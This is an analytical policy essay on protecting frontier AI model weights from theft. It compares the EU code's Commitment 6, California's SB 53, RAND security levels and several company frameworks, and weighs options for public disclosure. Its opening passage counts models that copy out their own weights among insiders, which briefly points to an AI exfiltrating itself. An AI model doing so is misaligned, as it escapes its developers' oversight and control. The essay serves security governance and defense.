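The code's definition of an insider is broader than the one Anthropic and Oliver Habryka argued about. It includes senior managers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and models that copy out their own weights. It depends on access to "sensitive organisational resources" rather than employment, so it probably covers a cloud provider's technician who has that access. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes staff who work with the weights, so it would fall short as a Security Goal, though Anthropic may have set a different goal for Europe.

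The code is vaguer about nation-states, which a company has to account for only if it expects them to attack. Any leading developer would find it hard to deny expecting such attacks, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned publicly about state hackers. But the company could still prepare only for routine state operations, because the code does not distinguish these from top-priority ones.

The code is clearer than SB 53 about how long the duty lasts. A company must protect a model's weights until it publishes them for download or securely deletes them, so selling access to the model does not end the duty. The duty does not cover any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is narrower than Google's, which can also apply when a competitor guards a similar model poorly.

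### How the final text differs from the SL3 draft

An earlier draft of the code referred to RAND's SL3 by name. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a company template that follows an earlier draft, also includes a commitment to SL4 once a company can reasonably foresee attackers of RAND's fourth class.

The final code describes almost the same attackers as RAND's SL3 without using the label, so an official can fairly easily convert a goal covering non-state external threats and insiders to SL3. The two differ more in what a company claims about its defenses. SL3 means that a system can likely stop these attackers, whereas a Security Goal lists attackers that the measures are "intended to protect against". The code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to obtain assurance that their measures meet the goal, but it doesn't set a probability of success. It also lets companies introduce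 measures in stages as their models become more capable.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, contained no key performance indicators, and none were expected in the final version. The draft strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

### The appendix and OpenAI's headings

Appendix 4 of the code lists 25 security objectives under five headings, with at least one measure for each. A company may replace most of the measures with others that achieve the same objective. RAND similarly holds that a developer can reach a security level without implementing every control in the benchmark.

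OpenAI's published list of controls follows the appendix closely, at least in its headings.

| Heading in the code's appendix | Heading in OpenAI's list | Measures in the appendix that OpenAI does not mention |
|---|---|---|
| General security mitigations | None | Email filtering, rules on removable media, regular software updates |
| Protection of unreleased model parameters | The same, with "weights" for "parameters" | A registry of every place that stores weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, confidential computing |
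| Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters | The same | Security reviews of software that can reach the weights |
| Insider threats | The same | Checks of training data for tampering |
| Security assurance | The same | Periodic integrity tests of staff |

OpenAI also lists approval by several people, which the appendix does not mention. OpenAI's row clearly addresses encryption and physical access, two of the six objectives under the heading on unreleased weights.

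The most important omission is a Security Goal that names an attacker, which Commitment 6 itself requires, rather than the appendix. OpenAI says the measures in its table are "to meet the goals described above", but the text above the table names no attacker. OpenAI may well have such a goal, because the document is only its public summary for Europe and a fuller text presumably exists. In California the summary is the framework, so OpenAI does not have to mark what it left out as a redaction or justify leaving it out.

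A developer that copied the appendix in full would not reveal its RAND level either. Many of the appendix's measures resemble those in RAND's SL2 and SL3 benchmarks. It also requires confidential computing, which RAND places at SL4, but only "as appropriate". The appendix calls for limits on output and on the number of people with less restricted access to the weights, but sets no figure for either. Its few numerical requirements include 256-bit encryption and a check of access rights at least every six months.

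### What the AI Office learns and what the public learns

Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must give it their framework without redactions within five business days of approving it. By the time they put a model on the market, they must normally also provide a Model Report, which contains:

- the Security Goal
- every security measure in place
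- an explanation of how the measures meet the goal, including how far they align with standards or guidance such as RAND's 2024 report
- any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow

A good Model Report would answer most of the five questions for a published framework. The AI Office might even learn which RAND level a company thinks it has reached, although the company could choose to cite another standard. Developers must normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months. Developers may redact reports only where national-security law requires it. This exception could matter for an American company with classified contracts.

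The timing is less useful for unreleased models. A company that kept a model like *AI 2027*'s Agent-2 for internal use would not have to file a Model Report on it, because the report is due when a model goes on sale. The company's report on a model it does sell must include a high-level description of its development plans for the next six months and any new security measures for more advanced models. That might give the AI Office some warning.

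The code also addresses silent theft better than the American laws do. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody has been hurt. The code awkwardly refers to breaches that the model's involvement "led to", but it defines exfiltration to include theft by "an unauthorised actor", so the duty probably covers theft by human spies. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model the company has never offered in Europe.

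The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code does not require them to indicate where they have done so. A published summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of security measures, but the code does not specifically require the Security Goal.

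Outsiders therefore have to judge companies from other documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares Commitment 6 with what each company has published. Its entry for Anthropic cites the voluntary ASL-3 standard.

### The case against telling the public more

Companies have good reason to keep some details secret because they would help attackers. A thief who knows how much data each researcher can take out in a month can copy the weights slowly enough to stay under that limit. Hackers who know which monitoring product a company uses can look for flaws in it, and spies who know which jobs come with encryption keys know whom to bribe.

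Companies can avoid the trade-off between informing readers and informing thieves by naming the class of attacker they can stop and keeping the details of their controls private. If a company says it can stop a ten-person criminal group, readers learn what kind of theft it expects to prevent, but the group does not learn how the company's network is arranged or where its guards are. Readers could not learn this from a general list of controls. Such lists mostly repeat measures that RAND and the EU have already published, so readers and thieves learn very little from them, while both would learn a great deal from a detailed list.

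This does not fully answer a second worry, that admitting to a low security level invites attack. If four companies announced SL3 and a fifth announced SL2, a criminal gang would know which one to try first. A capable state would probably learn less, since it can investigate the companies itself. States can also already read Anthropic's admission that it does not claim to stop them, and the press report on its and OpenAI's security reviews. The worry is therefore most serious for a company that criminals could rob, but the public also has the most reason to know about that company's weakness.

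Delaying publication would reduce the danger. A company could tell a regulator about a low security level immediately, fix the worst problems and publish the level later. The code has a similar compromise for outside researchers who test a model's behavior. A developer cannot hold back the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days unless publication would materially increase the risk. Security improvements would need a longer delay. RAND thought most of its urgent measures would take about a year, so a fixed delay of that length might be reasonable.

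Scales also go out of date, because better AI tools may let one criminal do what once took ten. A company could then fall from SL3 to SL2 without changing anything. The EU's definition has the same weakness, though it refers to attackers "roughly comparable" to ten professionals, which could include a smaller group with capable AI models. Companies can remedy this by dating each claim and repeating the assessment regularly. Lists of controls usually go out of date faster, because a control can become useless while the attacker it was meant to stop remains a threat.

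The last objection is that any company can claim a level. If nobody checks, an honest company that admits to SL2 looks worse than a careless one that claims SL3. xAI made and then dropped its claim about non-state thieves without publishing a test of it. California's ban on misleading statements deters deliberate lies, but companies can still overrate their security in good faith. I think this is the most serious of the four objections, but it is a reason to check companies' claims, and it applies equally to the descriptions they publish now.

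### A public target

The least revealing option is to publish the level a company wants to reach. It might write:

> By the end of 2027, we aim to protect the weights of our most capable models, released or not, against theft by criminal groups and our own staff (RAND's SL3).

A reader would learn what the company considers adequate and could complain if the company missed the date or dropped the target. But the sentence does not reveal how secure the weights are today. A thief would learn only that the company may not have reached the target yet, which is a modest hint to act before 2028. If the sentence appeared in an SB 53 framework, "we will" would commit the company to much more than "we aim to".

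METR has written a template for targets that depend on a model's abilities instead of a date. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the final EU code, suggests that a developer should have SL3 before it develops a model that could:

- carry out damaging cyberattacks at no more than the cost of human experts
- substantially help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons
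- complete machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than double the pace of researchers' work

Any developer that adopted the template would have needed SL3 almost immediately. METR notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already treated models as possibly past their own versions of the biological weapons threshold. The template is stricter than Google's framework, which recommends only SL2+ for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks.

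For models that automate AI research, however, METR's template requires only SL3 "or higher", while Google and Anthropic recommend SL4. Yet one of the template's example scenarios is the theft of such a model by a leading state, which SL3 is not designed to stop. METR warns that the suggested measures may not be sufficient and that the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

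### A level confirmed by an outsider

A company would reveal more by publishing its present level and the name of whoever tested it:

> In October 2026, an outside firm tried for three months to steal the weights of our most capable model, starting with an employee's credentials. The firm concluded that the weights had SL3 protection but not SL4.

A real statement would name the outside firm. Readers would learn the level, the date and roughly how demanding the test was, and could compare the company with others that published the same kind of sentence. A criminal gang would learn that it would probably fail, while a state would learn that nobody had confirmed the company could stop it, but not how to get in. A sentence reporting SL2 would be much more useful to criminals, so delaying publication would help in that case.

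In a November 2025 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard and made the case for outside checks. It pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify what companies say, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It cited bills in Illinois and Michigan that would require third-party audits. The paper does not discuss weight security specifically, but its criticism applies especially well there, because outsiders can test a released model but cannot lawfully test a data center's defenses without permission.

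The EU code calls for independent security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate. The company judges whether it is, so the code does not guarantee an outside test. Few leading developers are likely to decide that their security teams lack the expertise. METR's template keeps the same condition.

A company would normally choose and pay its outside assessor, and might prefer a lenient one. To address this, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. The proposal concerned evaluators who review a developer's models and risk assessments, but the same rules would suit security assessors. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report from the British defense and security institute RUSI, includes a model's "security posture" in what third parties may evaluate.

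Thieves can also get in through assessors, who learn where a company's defenses are weak by testing them. Anthropic would require outsiders with privileged access to protect that access in proportion to the harm they could cause. It is also unclear what an assessor would certify at SL4 and SL5, because RAND's experts disagreed about which defenses work. A public confirmation is therefore most practical at SL2 and SL3.

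### A full report to the government

The third option reveals the most in total, but mainly to officials. The public might see only this:

> We have given the government a full account of our defenses and our latest test results. In general terms, we protect our weights from outsiders and staff through encryption, limits on access and monitoring.

Readers would learn that an official could examine the details, but not whether any official had done so or what they concluded. The second sentence would be equally true of a company at SL2 and one at SL4. Thieves would learn almost nothing from the summary, but the government's copy would be valuable to them, particularly if one office held reports on every major developer's defenses and their known weaknesses.

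The EU already has a version of this system, and Anthropic proposed one for the United States in June 2026. Its proposals would require developers to maintain a security program that covers their whole development environment and is robust to outsiders and insiders. Developers would describe the program publicly "at a general level" and give a government agency detailed documentation on request. They would also test their defenses regularly and tell the agency which categories of weakness they had found and how far they had fixed them.

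This would give the agency less than the EU code gives the AI Office in one respect, because the agency would have to ask for the documentation. But it would routinely hear about tests, and Anthropic also suggests trials of penetration tests run by or jointly with government agencies. Taking part in a test would give officials much better evidence than reading about it.

The proposals call for less public disclosure than Anthropic has already made. Anthropic's ASL-3 report listed which attackers were in and out of scope, but a rival could meet the proposals' standard of describing security "at a general level" with a paragraph about encryption. The proposals set a higher standard for risk reports, which should let the public "reach a similar overall conclusion" about risk as someone with all the company's information. A general description of security could not meet that standard for the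 risk of model weight theft.

Confidential reporting would be much more useful to the public if the agency published one sentence on each company, naming the attackers the company prepares for and stating whether the latest tests supported its claim. This would give readers nearly as much information as an outside assessor's published finding, without giving thieves any more. The agency would need enough skilled staff to vouch for what it publishes, and it would face the same question of when to publish a low result.

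### Setting a minimum as well as requiring disclosure

None of these options requires a company to be secure. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that SB 53 would let a company say it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. The group wanted a federal agency with the power to set minimum safety measures and change what frameworks must cover. Such an agency could require SL3 for models above a certain capability level and raise the requirement later without a new act of Congress.

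The group cited New York's RAISE Act as a better model because the version lawmakers had passed required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections. New York removed that requirement four months later. Anthropic's proposed security program would restore a similar requirement by making developers scale their protection "to the consequences of compromise". This would be a real duty, but the proposal doesn't specify which attackers to defend against or what level of security to reach, so a company and its regulator could disagree about whether the company had met it.
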